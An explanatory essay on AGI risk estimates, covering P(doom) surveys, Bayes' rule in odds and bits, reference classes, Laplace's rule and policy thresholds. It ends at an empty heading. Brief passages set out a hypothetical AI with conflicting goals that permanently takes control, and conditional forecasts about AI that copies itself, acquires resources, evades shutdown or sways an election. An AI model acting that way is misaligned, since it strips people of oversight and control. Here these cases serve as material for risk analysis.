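# Priors and the Ranking of Arguments about AGI Risk

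## Priors, evidence and what counts as AGI risk

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Many researchers worry that building it could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Others think the worry is close to baseless. People often state their view as a probability of doom, or P(doom), and their estimates differ widely. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who estimates 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks the probability is effectively zero.

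Most published estimates fall well inside that range. In 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports this estimate and also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

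Panels of specialists tend to give estimates at or below that level. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts in May and June 2026 how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid, which means that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. An older and much larger survey, the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, received 2,704 responses on the long-run effect of human-level machine intelligence. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. The mean was 9%, because a minority gave much higher numbers.

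The public's answers are harder to put on the same scale because pollsters mostly ask about concern rather than probability. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. On a similar question, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the concerned share rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but hardly changed among conservatives (45%, then 44%). Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a question closer to one about probability. Of 3,008 registered US voters, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

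Among researchers too, how much someone worries about a risk can differ from how probable they think it is. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a University College London team asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. About 3% named existential risk, against 11% for malicious use. The 3% counts only researchers whose greatest worry was existential risk, so it doesn't estimate the danger or even the share of researchers who take it seriously. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance can still worry most about fraud or misinformation.

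### What P(doom) is a probability of

Some of this spread exists only because people are answering different questions. The largest ambiguity is in the outcome. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) uses "x-risk" to mean only extinction by AI. Other people include disempowerment, in which humans live on, perhaps comfortably, while AI systems make the decisions that matter and nobody can take that power back. Still others count any future that loses most of its potential value, such as one where people keep control of Earth but get almost none of the benefit that the rest of the universe might have offered. Many people call that last outcome doom, but it is not an existential catastrophe as defined above as long as humanity still controls its own future.

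The more broadly a question defines the outcome, the higher the probability estimate should be. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an earlier survey of people working on AI risk, observed that wordings about the future falling short of its "maximum potential" call for especially high estimates, since humans are unlikely to arrange things perfectly. The same commenter had answered 65% and expected reputable colleagues to answer 10%. Part of such a gap may be a disagreement about ethics, specifically how much better the future could have been, rather than about AI.

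Even within one group of experts, estimates of AI risk vary widely with the outcome being forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median probability of 62% to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. For the death of a tenth of humanity by the same year, their medians were 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts gave a median of 12% to an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100, and 3% to extinction from AI. Hadshar wrote up the tournament with the same institute.

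The word "catastrophic" has no fixed meaning either. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, polled 272 experts in late 2025, who gave on average a 21.5% probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's medians for 2030 are much lower, from 0.08% to 1%, but they are for the death of a tenth of humanity. Saeri and colleagues counted harm as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A tenth of humanity is about 800 times as many deaths, and the financial threshold requires none, so we can't tell from these figures whether the two panels disagree.

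It can also be unclear whether AI caused a catastrophe, such as when a terrorist group uses an AI model to design a virus, or when faulty AI warning systems lead two states into nuclear war by mistake. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the non-AI routes as substantial risks in their own right. Two people could expect the same futures and still disagree about how much of the risk to classify as "AI risk".

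The second big ambiguity is between "given AGI" and "by 2100". The 2023 survey question took human-level machine intelligence for granted and asked what would follow. A question with a date attached also depends on whether and when AGI arrives. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most members of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and, if that happens, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039. Suppose someone adopts those figures and also thinks that AGI, whenever it comes, has a 10% chance of leading to an existential catastrophe. Leaving aside disasters from weaker AI, this person can honestly report any of the following:

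- 10%, given AGI
- at most 8% by 2100 (0.8 × 0.1)
- at most 2% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25 × 0.1)

Surveys define "AGI" differently. The Forecasting Research Institute required a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Field required only that a system be better at science, technology, engineering and mathematics research than the best human scientists. An AI that did this at more than five times the cost of human labour would meet Field's definition but not the Institute's.

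A fair amount of the disagreement would disappear if people agreed on an outcome, a date and a condition, but a lot would remain. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of accurate prediction, gave a median probability of 2.13% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 0.38% for extinction. The experts' medians were 12% and 3%. Both groups answered the same questions, so better definitions cannot account for the gap.

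### Bayes' rule in odds form

Probability theory provides the usual tool for analysing the rest of the gap. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. A person's prior is their credence before taking a given argument or piece of evidence into account, and their posterior is their credence afterwards.

The arithmetic is simplest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. (To go back, divide the odds by one plus the odds.) The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, which bears the name of the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, then takes one line:

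**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

In symbols, with H for the claim and E for the evidence:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The vertical bar means "given". The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, which gives P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E). Dividing this equation by the corresponding one for not-H cancels P(E).

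A disease might affect 1 person in 100, and a test for it might come out positive for 90% of those who have the disease and 9% of those who don't. The prior odds that a person picked at random has the disease are 1 to 99. A positive result is ten times as probable with the disease as without it, so the likelihood ratio is 10 and the posterior odds are 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. Many people expect something nearer 90%, but most positive results come from healthy people. Among 10,000 people, 90 of the 100 with the disease test positive, and so do 891 of the 9,900 without it, so only 90 of the 981 people who test positive are ill.

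A negative result has a likelihood ratio below 1, so it lowers the probability of disease. It occurs in 10% of people with the disease and 91% of people without it, which gives a ratio of about 0.11 and reduces the probability from 1% to about 0.1%.

Evidence is often convenient to measure in bits. One bit is evidence that doubles the odds, which is a likelihood ratio of 2. Two bits multiply the odds by 4, and three bits by 8. The positive test, with its ratio of 10, supplies about 3.3 bits. Because bits add where ratios multiply, they make it easy to say how far apart two people are. The tournament's experts put the probability of extinction at 3% and its superforecasters at 0.38%, which are odds of about 1 to 32 and 1 to 262. These differ by a factor of about eight, or three bits, which is a little less than the evidence from one positive result on the test above. Someone at 1% and someone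 at 99% are about 13 bits apart.

It is hard to tell from percentages how much evidence a change in probability requires. Raising a probability from 50% to 99% doesn't even double it, but takes as much evidence (6.6 bits) as raising it from 1% to 50%.

### Three questions about an argument

Test results come with known error rates. Arguments don't, and people who call an argument "good" or "bad" may be judging quite different things. Here is a simplified argument for AGI risk:

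1. Companies will build AI systems that far exceed people at planning, persuasion and technical work.
2. At least one such system will have goals that conflict with humanity keeping control of its future.
3. If a system like that exists, it will permanently take control.

Therefore, an existential catastrophe will happen.

The argument is valid, meaning that if all three premises are true, the conclusion must be true. People can agree that it is valid whatever they think of AI.

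Most of the open dispute is about whether the premises are true. Field asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, with several claims that bear on such premises. One was "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", which would refute the third premise if true. Overall, 35% agreed. The average score was 2.93 among academics, close to neutral, and 1.29 among AI safety researchers, close to the strongest possible disagreement. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, so their average is rough. Academics and safety researchers could accept every step of the logic above and still disagree about the third premise.

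An argument's evidential force is how far it should move a particular reader. This is the likelihood ratio again, and validity does not determine it. "AGI will cause a catastrophe, therefore AGI will cause a catastrophe" is valid, and its premise may even be true, but it should move nobody. An invalid argument can still have force. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he cited his age but also warned that AI was increasingly dangerous. It does not follow that AI is dangerous, but a well-informed insider is probably more likely to give such a warning if the danger is real than if it isn't, so the warning is some evidence. Its strength depends on how far experts deserve trust on this subject.

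It is less obvious what counts as the evidence when considering an argument than when considering a test or a warning. One reasonable answer is that the evidence is the existence of an argument this good that has held up under criticism. The likelihood ratio is then the probability of finding such an argument if the conclusion is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the conclusion is false. Clever people can build plausible arguments for false conclusions, so the ratio can be close to 1 even when a reader cannot find the flaw.

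### What a prior already contains

A prior is a credence held before a particular piece of evidence, not before any evidence at all. After one positive test, the patient's credence of 9% is a posterior. If the doctor orders a second test, the same 9% becomes the prior for that test. If the two tests err independently, a second positive result multiplies the odds by 10 again, from 10:99 to 100:99, which is a probability of just over 50%. Even the original 1% came from evidence, a count of how many people have the disease.

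The mathematician Gowers offers a good real-life example of a prior about AI. Until recently, Gowers worried more about climate change than about extinction from AI, but knew that many very intelligent people disagreed and was aware of having thought much less about AI than about climate change. In 2026 Gowers joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety and decided it was time to think the question through. Whatever credence Gowers held then was a prior with respect to the thinking that followed, though it already reflected other people's opinions and years of general knowledge about technology.

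This matters when two people compare priors. One may mean the credence they had before they had heard of AI risk, while the other may mean the credence they held last week, after a decade of reading about it but before opening a particular essay. Suppose both say 1%, and both then read the argument about planning, goals and control set out above. The first person should raise their estimate according to the argument's strength, because the argument is new evidence to them. The second person's 1% already takes the argument into account, perhaps along with the best replies, so raising it after rereading the argument would count the same evidence twice.

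## How one argument leads to different verdicts

Suppose several people hear an argument for AGI risk for the first time and agree on how strong it is as evidence, so they all apply the same likelihood ratio. They can still reach very different conclusions, because they multiply that ratio by different prior odds. The table gives the posterior probability for four priors and three strengths of evidence.

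| Prior | Ratio of 2 (1 bit) | Ratio of 10 (3.3 bits) | Ratio of 100 (6.6 bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12% | 0.24% | 1.2% | 11% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 13% | 23% | 60% | 94% |
| 50% | 67% | 91% | 99% |

In the third row, for example, a ratio of 10 turns odds of 0.149 to 1 (13%) into 1.49 to 1 (60%).

Someone who starts at 13% and accepts an argument with a likelihood ratio of 10 should raise their probability of catastrophe to about 60%. Someone who starts at 1% and accepts the same argument should raise theirs to only about 9%. If asked whether the argument had convinced them that a catastrophe is likely, the first would say yes and the second no, even though they agree on how strong the argument is.

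For the same reason, nobody can tell from a reader's conclusion alone how strong that reader found an argument. A person who ends up near 10% may have started at 1% and applied a likelihood ratio of 10, or started at 0.12% and applied a ratio of 100. To reach even odds, a reader needs a ratio of about 7 if their prior is 13%, 99 if it is 1%, and 832 if it is 0.12%.

### Zoellner's one bit

Logan Zoellner's *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contains a real update of this kind. Zoellner wanted to explain a P(doom) of 2–20%, which is very low by the forum's standards. The prior was 13%, which was then the probability on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, that AI would wipe out humanity before 2100. Zoellner ignored the arguments that seemed bad and counted the weak ones together as one bit of evidence, since most of them restate the thought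 that something so powerful and unpredictable might destroy us. The result, according to Zoellner, was 30%.

Zoellner's posterior should have been 23%, not 30%. One bit of evidence doubles the odds, and a prior of 13% is odds of 0.149 to 1, so the posterior odds are 0.30 to 1. Dividing 0.30 by 1.30 gives 23%. Zoellner probably forgot that last step and read odds of 0.30 as a probability of 30%. The weak arguments would need a likelihood ratio of about 2.9, or 1.5 bits, to raise the probability from 13% to 30%.

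The slip is easy to make because odds and probabilities almost coincide when both are small. A probability of 1% is odds of 0.0101 to 1, a difference too small to notice. But from a prior of 50%, one bit of evidence gives odds of 2 to 1, which would be 200% if read as a probability. A reader of Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online tutorial, made the same mistake in an exercise where 11% of oysters contain pearls and those with pearls are half as likely to be blue as those without. The reader calculated the chance of finding a pearl in a blue oyster by two methods, got 5.8% and 6.1%, and asked why they differed before realising that the second figure was odds.

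The corrected figure fits Zoellner's position better. Zoellner assumed for the sake of argument that nobody betting on Manifold had ever heard that AGI might be bad. Most of them surely had, so the 13% already reflects some of that one bit of evidence, and the answer should be between 13% and 23%. That is near the top of the 2–20% range Zoellner set out to defend, while 30% is well outside it.

Some commenters applied the same weak arguments to a different prior. One claimed to believe basically nothing beyond the weak argument, and put the probability of doom given strong AI at 10–90%. Another agreed that the arguments for doom were incomplete or bad, but thought the arguments for survival were no better. This commenter therefore started from about 50%, and said that this prior still dominated the total. Zoellner's one bit of evidence would raise 50% to 67%. Part of the difference arises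 because Manifold's question has a deadline, while these commenters were considering what follows AGI. But they also disagreed with Zoellner about the prior, and neither thought that Zoellner had overlooked a strong argument.

### The gap in bits and the gap in percentage points

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition:

**log₂(posterior odds) = log₂(prior odds) + log₂(likelihood ratio)**

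The last term is the evidence in bits. If Alice and Bob accept the same likelihood ratio, they add the same number of bits to their log-odds. That term cancels when Bob's equation is subtracted from Alice's, so the argument does not change the distance between their log-odds.

Percentage points behave differently. Suppose Alice starts at 1% and Bob at 13%. Their odds differ by a factor of 14.8, or 3.9 bits.

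| Likelihood ratio both accept | Alice | Bob | Gap in points | Gap in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/10 (evidence against) | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| 1 (no evidence) | 1% | 13% | 12 | 3.9 |
| 26 | 21% | 80% | 59 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 99.9% | 0.9 | 3.9 |

The gap in percentage points between Alice and Bob is widest at a likelihood ratio of about 26, because that ratio puts them equally far on either side of 50%. They agree about the evidence throughout, and their initial disagreement, measured as the ratio of their odds, never changes. An observer who watched only the percentages would wrongly conclude that a good argument had polarised them and that overwhelming evidence, in either direction, had reconciled them.

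*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2023) describes an eight-week discussion between 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 people concerned about it. At the end, the median sceptic gave an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 a probability of 0.12%, and the median concerned participant gave it 20%. The researchers measured changes of mind on a log scale because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. On that scale, the first move is one bit and the second is about a third of a bit.

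In odds, the two groups stood at 1 to 832 and 1 to 4, a factor of 208, or 7.7 bits. Some gaps that look much larger in percentage points are smaller in odds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median person in a self-selected audience at Harvard gave AI a 40–60% chance of causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median AI researcher gave 5% on a nearly identical question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The gap between 5% and 50%, the middle of the audience's band, is 45 percentage points, more than twice the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group, but it is only a factor of 19 in odds, or 4.2 bits.

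The scale has no ends, so answers of 0% and 100%, taken literally, are infinitely far apart. No evidence could bring them closer, since zero odds multiplied by any ratio are still zero. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) points out that some AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave these answers. Presumably most people who write 0% mean a small probability.

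### What 7.7 bits would be like

A likelihood ratio of 208 is not unusual for a medical test. *Performance of self-performed SARS-CoV-2 rapid antigen test* pools 45 studies of rapid tests for COVID-19. A positive result was about 118 times as probable in infected people as in uninfected ones, and about 240 times for one brand, BinaxNOW. So one positive test can provide about as much evidence as the sceptics would need to reach the concerned group's estimate.

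Ordinary conversation can supply much stronger evidence. In *Strong evidence is common*, Xu estimates that hearing a stranger give their name provides about 24 bits, because it turns a prior of perhaps one in a million into odds of about 20 to 1. Xu suggests that likelihood ratios of 200 may often be easy to get. A reply, *Weak Evidence is Common*, limits the point to questions where sources are mostly honest and priors are tiny, such as people's names. As a counterexample, it notes that ChatGPT calling a complicated technical claim correct is only weak evidence for the claim. An argument about AGI seems closer to this second case, because people rarely get their own names wrong, but nobody has a record of how often such arguments turn out to be right.

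The sceptics' own conditional forecasts give a better idea of what it would take to move them. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how probable a catastrophe would be if certain things happened by 2030. The median sceptic, normally at about 0.1%, went to:

- 1% if evaluators found that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown
- 1.3% if AIs killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events
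- 1.5% if an AI autonomously changed or heavily influenced the result of a democratic election

These correspond to multiplying the odds by roughly 10, 13 and 15, so even the rigged election would supply only about half of the 7.7 bits. Together, the election and the killings would multiply the odds by about 200 if each counted in full. They probably wouldn't both count in full, because whatever caused one would make the other less surprising.

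Even evidence that strong would not bring the groups together if both accepted it at the same strength. A likelihood ratio of 208 takes a sceptic from 0.12% to 20%, but it also takes a concerned participant from 20% to 98%. The gap in bits can close only if one side has evidence that the other lacks, or if the two disagree about how strong some piece of evidence is. They did disagree about the killings, which would alarm the sceptics but slightly reassure the concerned participants. The median concerned participant gave a catastrophe a 17% chance if the killings happened and 23% if they didn't.

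### From a probability to a policy

Several people who replied to Zoellner had no strong objection to 2–20% as an estimate but objected to treating it as low. One thought the range reasonable and easily high enough to act on. Another said it still made AI risk the most important thing in the world. A third, with a similar estimate, wanted to mobilise the whole planet as though for total war, if that would help. One of the sceptics studied by Rosenberg and colleagues similarly saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies.

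Doctors face a similar choice when they aren't sure that a patient has a disease, and *The threshold model revisited* sets out the classic way of analysing it, which Pauker and Kassirer devised. In a simple version, treatment does an amount of good B if the patient has the disease and an amount of harm H if not. If the probability of disease is p, withholding treatment has an expected loss of p × B, and giving it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × H. Treatment is the better choice when

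p × B > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as **p > 1 / (1 + B/H)**

If the benefit of treatment is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease exceeds 10%. The threshold varies widely with the stakes. In the examples from *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, clinicians may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, but they want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before giving chemotherapy.

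For AI policy, let p be the probability that AGI causes a catastrophe if nobody adopts the policy. B is the good the policy does if there would otherwise have been a catastrophe, and H is the harm it does if there wouldn't have been, through expense, delay and lost benefits. Someone who puts p at 20% should favour any policy with a ratio of B to H above 4, while someone who puts it at 2% needs a ratio above 49. Both will support a policy with a ratio of 100 and oppose one with a ratio of 2, but they will disagree about one with a ratio of 20. Someone who puts p at 0.12% would reject all three, because they would need a ratio above 832.

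The people who replied to Zoellner were right about cheap precautions, but wrong if they meant that 2% and 20% always call for the same response. Safety testing might easily be worthwhile at 2%. A total-war mobilisation would cost so much that it is worthwhile only if B is vast, for instance because it includes all the future generations who would otherwise never live. Counting them can make the threshold so low that almost any danger justifies drastic action. In the same thread, one commenter objected that nobody can worry about everything conceivable, and another answered that few things could reasonably have a probability of doom above 1%. That answers the objection if the threshold is 1%, but someone with a threshold of one in a million would also have to act on far less likely dangers.

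Combining the threshold with Bayes' rule gives a single test for acting:

**prior odds × likelihood ratio × B/H > 1**

In this test, higher stakes have the same effect as stronger evidence. If someone at 2% comes to think a policy's benefit-to-harm ratio is 12 times higher than they had assumed, their reason to support it grows as much as it would from 3.6 bits of evidence, which would raise their probability to 20%.

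Two people with the same probability can also favour different policies. Suppose Alice and Bob both put the danger at 5%. Alice thinks a pause in AI development would do 50 times as much good if the danger is real as it would do harm if it isn't, so she favours a pause at any probability above 2%. Bob agrees about the stakes but thinks there is a 90% chance that rival developers would ignore the pause and make it useless, while its harms would remain. That cuts the ratio of good to harm to 5 and raises his threshold to 17%, so he opposes the pause.

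Arguments like Bob's are common. *Why They Disagree* (2025) catalogues speakers' chains of reasoning about AI risk. One claim in these chains is that fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions, which concerns H. Another is that if the danger is centuries away, acting now would achieve little and later generations will be better placed to respond, which is a reason to think B is small. Someone could accept both claims and still expect AI to cause a catastrophe eventually.

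Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, tested the threshold model on 41 people, nearly all practising physicians. In the cases about pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, they kept the probability of disease at 50% and varied only the benefits and harms of treatment. As the model predicts, fewer physicians across the study chose to treat when the ratio of benefit to harm was lower. But a model that also included intuition and anticipated regret predicted individual physicians' choices better than the formula above, even though the researchers had told the physicians what threshold the formula implied.

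Even people who agree on the probability, the benefits and the harms may disagree about who should act. The experts polled by Saeri and colleagues disagreed about whether infrastructure providers are responsible for risks that arise when many AI agents interact. Saeri and colleagues see this mostly as a dispute about who should be liable, which more data would not resolve.

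## Priors taken from the historical record and from expert opinion

In the medical example, the 1% prior came from counting patients. There are no past AGIs to count, so people who want a prior for AGI risk usually count something that resembles AGI or use experts' estimates.

### The rule of succession

The standard way to turn a clean record into a probability is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. If an event has not happened in any of n trials, the rule gives it a probability of

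**1 / (n + 2)**

on the next trial. If it has happened s times, the numerator becomes s + 1.

The rule follows from Bayes' rule and one assumption. Let p be the unknown probability of the event on each trial, and suppose that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start. The chance of n uneventful trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a clean record favours small values of p. Averaging over all values, weighted by how well each fits the record, gives

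P(no event next time) = ∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹ dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

which leaves 1/(n + 2) for the event.

Suppose people have introduced 100 major technologies, from the plough to the internet. None has made humanity extinct, so Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one, AGI, a 1 in 102 chance of doing so, or about 1%. Other lists lead to very different estimates.

| What someone counts | Cases | Extinctions | The rule gives |
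| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Major technologies | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| Technologies that might be able to kill everyone (nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens) | 2 | 0 | 25% |
| Mammal species living alongside humans over the past 500 years | about 5,600 | about 80 | 1.4% |
| Other kinds of human that met *Homo sapiens* (Neanderthals, Denisovans) | 2 | 2 | 75% |

The last two rows describe contact between a more capable species and a less capable one. The 75% is based on only two cases, and archaeologists disagree about how far *Homo sapiens* caused either disappearance. But the 1.4% is too low for existential catastrophe as defined here, because it leaves out species that survived but lost control of their future, such as chimpanzees, which keep only as much forest as people allow.

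The result also depends on which years count as trials. After n trials without an event, the rule gives a probability of m/(n + m + 1) that at least one will occur in the next m trials. Someone who treats each of humanity's roughly 300,000 years as a trial gets a 0.02% chance of extinction in the 74 years to 2100. Someone who starts counting in 1945, when humans first had nuclear weapons, gets 47%.

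### The reference class problem

A reference class is the set of past cases that someone treats as comparable to the current one, and its base rate is how often the outcome occurred in those cases. The English logician John Venn pointed out in 1866 that every case belongs to many classes with different base rates. In his example, nine out of ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with consumption benefit from it. Both statistics can be true, but they don't settle whether John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, should go.

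A natural answer is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics, which here is consumptive Englishmen. For AGI, the narrowest class has no members, and the technologies and species in the table are wider classes that share only some of AGI's features.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects Bayesians too, even though they can start from any consistent set of credences. A theory of probability that allows any starting point gives no guidance on what to believe. To give guidance, it has to specify which facts about a case matter, and that again requires choosing a reference class.

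Someone unsure which class is right can average over several. Suppose they give a weight of 90% to the class of technologies, which has a prior of 1%, and 10% to the class of other kinds of human, which has a prior of 75%. The average is 8.4%, nearly all of it from the class they think is probably wrong. To stay below 2%, they would have to give the second class a weight of less than 1.4%. This sensitivity to small weights is a good reason not to be very confident in the 1%, but it also means that anyone can push up the average by proposing an alarming class and asking for a small weight.

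The choice of reference class often depends on an argument about AGI. People who compare AGI with a new species do so because they expect it to pursue goals of its own, which ploughs and power stations don't. That expectation can be used as evidence to raise a prior of 1% or as a reason to choose a class with a higher base rate, but using it for both counts it twice.

### Failed predictions of doom

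Some people also argue more informally from history that fears about AI will come to nothing, as past fears about overpopulation, global cooling and coffee did.

A single example of a baseless fear provides almost no evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Everyone already knows that some fears were baseless, and a person looking for such a fear would find one whether or not AI is dangerous, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. The same applies to a single example of an eminent expert being wrong about what is impossible, since hardly anyone doubts that this happens. In 1933, for instance, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms, and within about a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

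A long list of past cases would be better evidence, provided its compiler didn't choose them by how they turned out. It would have to include dangers that people worried about too little, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. It would also need a rule for how to count warnings that people acted on. For example, programmers spent years fixing software that might fail on 1 January 2000, and little went wrong that day, which may have been because the warning was exaggerated or because the fixes it prompted worked.

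In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Safety*, Collins and Collins look for features that separate accurate predictions of doom from inaccurate ones, and conclude that fears about AI may be misplaced. One feature they stress is that legitimate concerns come with solutions people can act on. This more systematic approach improves on citing single examples, but a danger can be real before anyone knows what to do about it.

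Even a fair list might not support a low prior. Suppose nine out of ten predicted disasters on it never happened. The base rate would then be 10%, which is a high prior for something as serious as an existential catastrophe. A record of false alarms is mainly a reason to give less weight to the next alarm. If a smoke detector goes off whenever someone makes toast, its alarm is weak evidence of a fire, but a fire is no less likely than if the detector were silent.

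Predictions of human extinction have a special problem as a reference class, because nobody would be alive to record one that came true. Anyone who looks back will find that all such predictions failed, however dangerous the past was.

Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence from survival. On one view, people could not have observed anything but survival, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the clean record is no evidence about the risk. John Leslie's example of a prisoner who faces a firing squad and hears every marksman miss supports the other side. The prisoner could not have observed being dead, but can still reasonably suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

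The dispute over how far humanity's survival counts as evidence has only a limited effect on estimates of AGI risk. If 100 technologies each had a 1% chance of causing extinction, humanity had a 37% chance of surviving them all, compared with 99% if each had a 0.01% chance. Even if survival counts in full, it favours the lower figure by a ratio of only 2.7, or 1.4 bits. The dispute also doesn't extend to smaller disasters. If a technology had suddenly killed a tenth of humanity, many people would have survived to record it, so the absence of such a case is ordinary evidence.

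### Semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tried to make these choices less arbitrary for the narrower question of when AGI will arrive. Open Philanthropy's introduction to the work, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. It dates the start of the field of AI to a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College.

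Davidson's model treats every year since then as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The rule of succession would give the first year a 50% chance, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a lower "first-trial probability", guided by how research fields with similarly ambitious goals have fared. If this probability is f, then in the simplest version the chance of success after n failures is

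**1 / (n + 1/f)**

which is Laplace's rule again when f is 1/2. By the end of 2020 the field had gone 64 years without AGI. The formula then implies a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 if f is 1/2, 9% if f is 1/100, and 1.5% if f is 1/1,000.

Davidson also varied the start date and the number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly repeated failure lowers the estimate. A trial can be a calendar year, a year of one researcher's work, or a given increase in computing power. The last two definitions make AGI more likely to come early, because research effort and computing power have both grown fast. *Report on semi-informative priors* (Davidson, 2021) gave a central estimate of 8% for AGI by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100, with a range from 5% to 35%.

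The semi-informative priors model turns a vague dispute about whether AGI is "like" other technologies into one about a few numbers. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, the research group Epoch AI's visual explanation of the model, called the approach useless because a "first trial" is not a clear-cut event and has no sensible probability. Nobody can look up f, but anyone can see how much it and the model's other numbers matter.

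The model, which extrapolates from the run of failed trials since 1956, is only a starting point because it deliberately leaves out most of what people know about current AI systems. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel could use that knowledge, and the median expert's figures imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The model also doesn't cover what happens after AGI arrives, and there is no similar record from which to extrapolate that.

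### Borrowing a prior from other people

People who don't trust themselves to choose a reference class can defer to someone else. Deferring works well in weather forecasting, where forecasters make thousands of predictions and soon learn which were right. No group has a comparable record on AI catastrophe, so someone who wants to defer has to choose among sources such as AI researchers, specialists in AI risk, superforecasters and prediction markets without one.

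Prediction markets have a good general record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms, with forecasts made hours to years ahead. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, though they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A market on human extinction has the additional flaw that nobody could collect the winnings, so even a trader who thinks extinction is likely has no financial reason to bet on it.

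Experts' forecasts may depend less on their profession than people suppose. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 post about its expert panel, compares the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. But those forecasts were mainly about the speed and effects of AI progress. The panel as a whole expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

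The method of averaging can matter much more. The ordinary average of the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% in the 2023 discussion is 10%, but averaging the log-odds gives 1.7%. The ordinary average suits someone who thinks one side is right but can't tell which. Averaging the log-odds treats the two estimates as equally noisy measurements of the same thing.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

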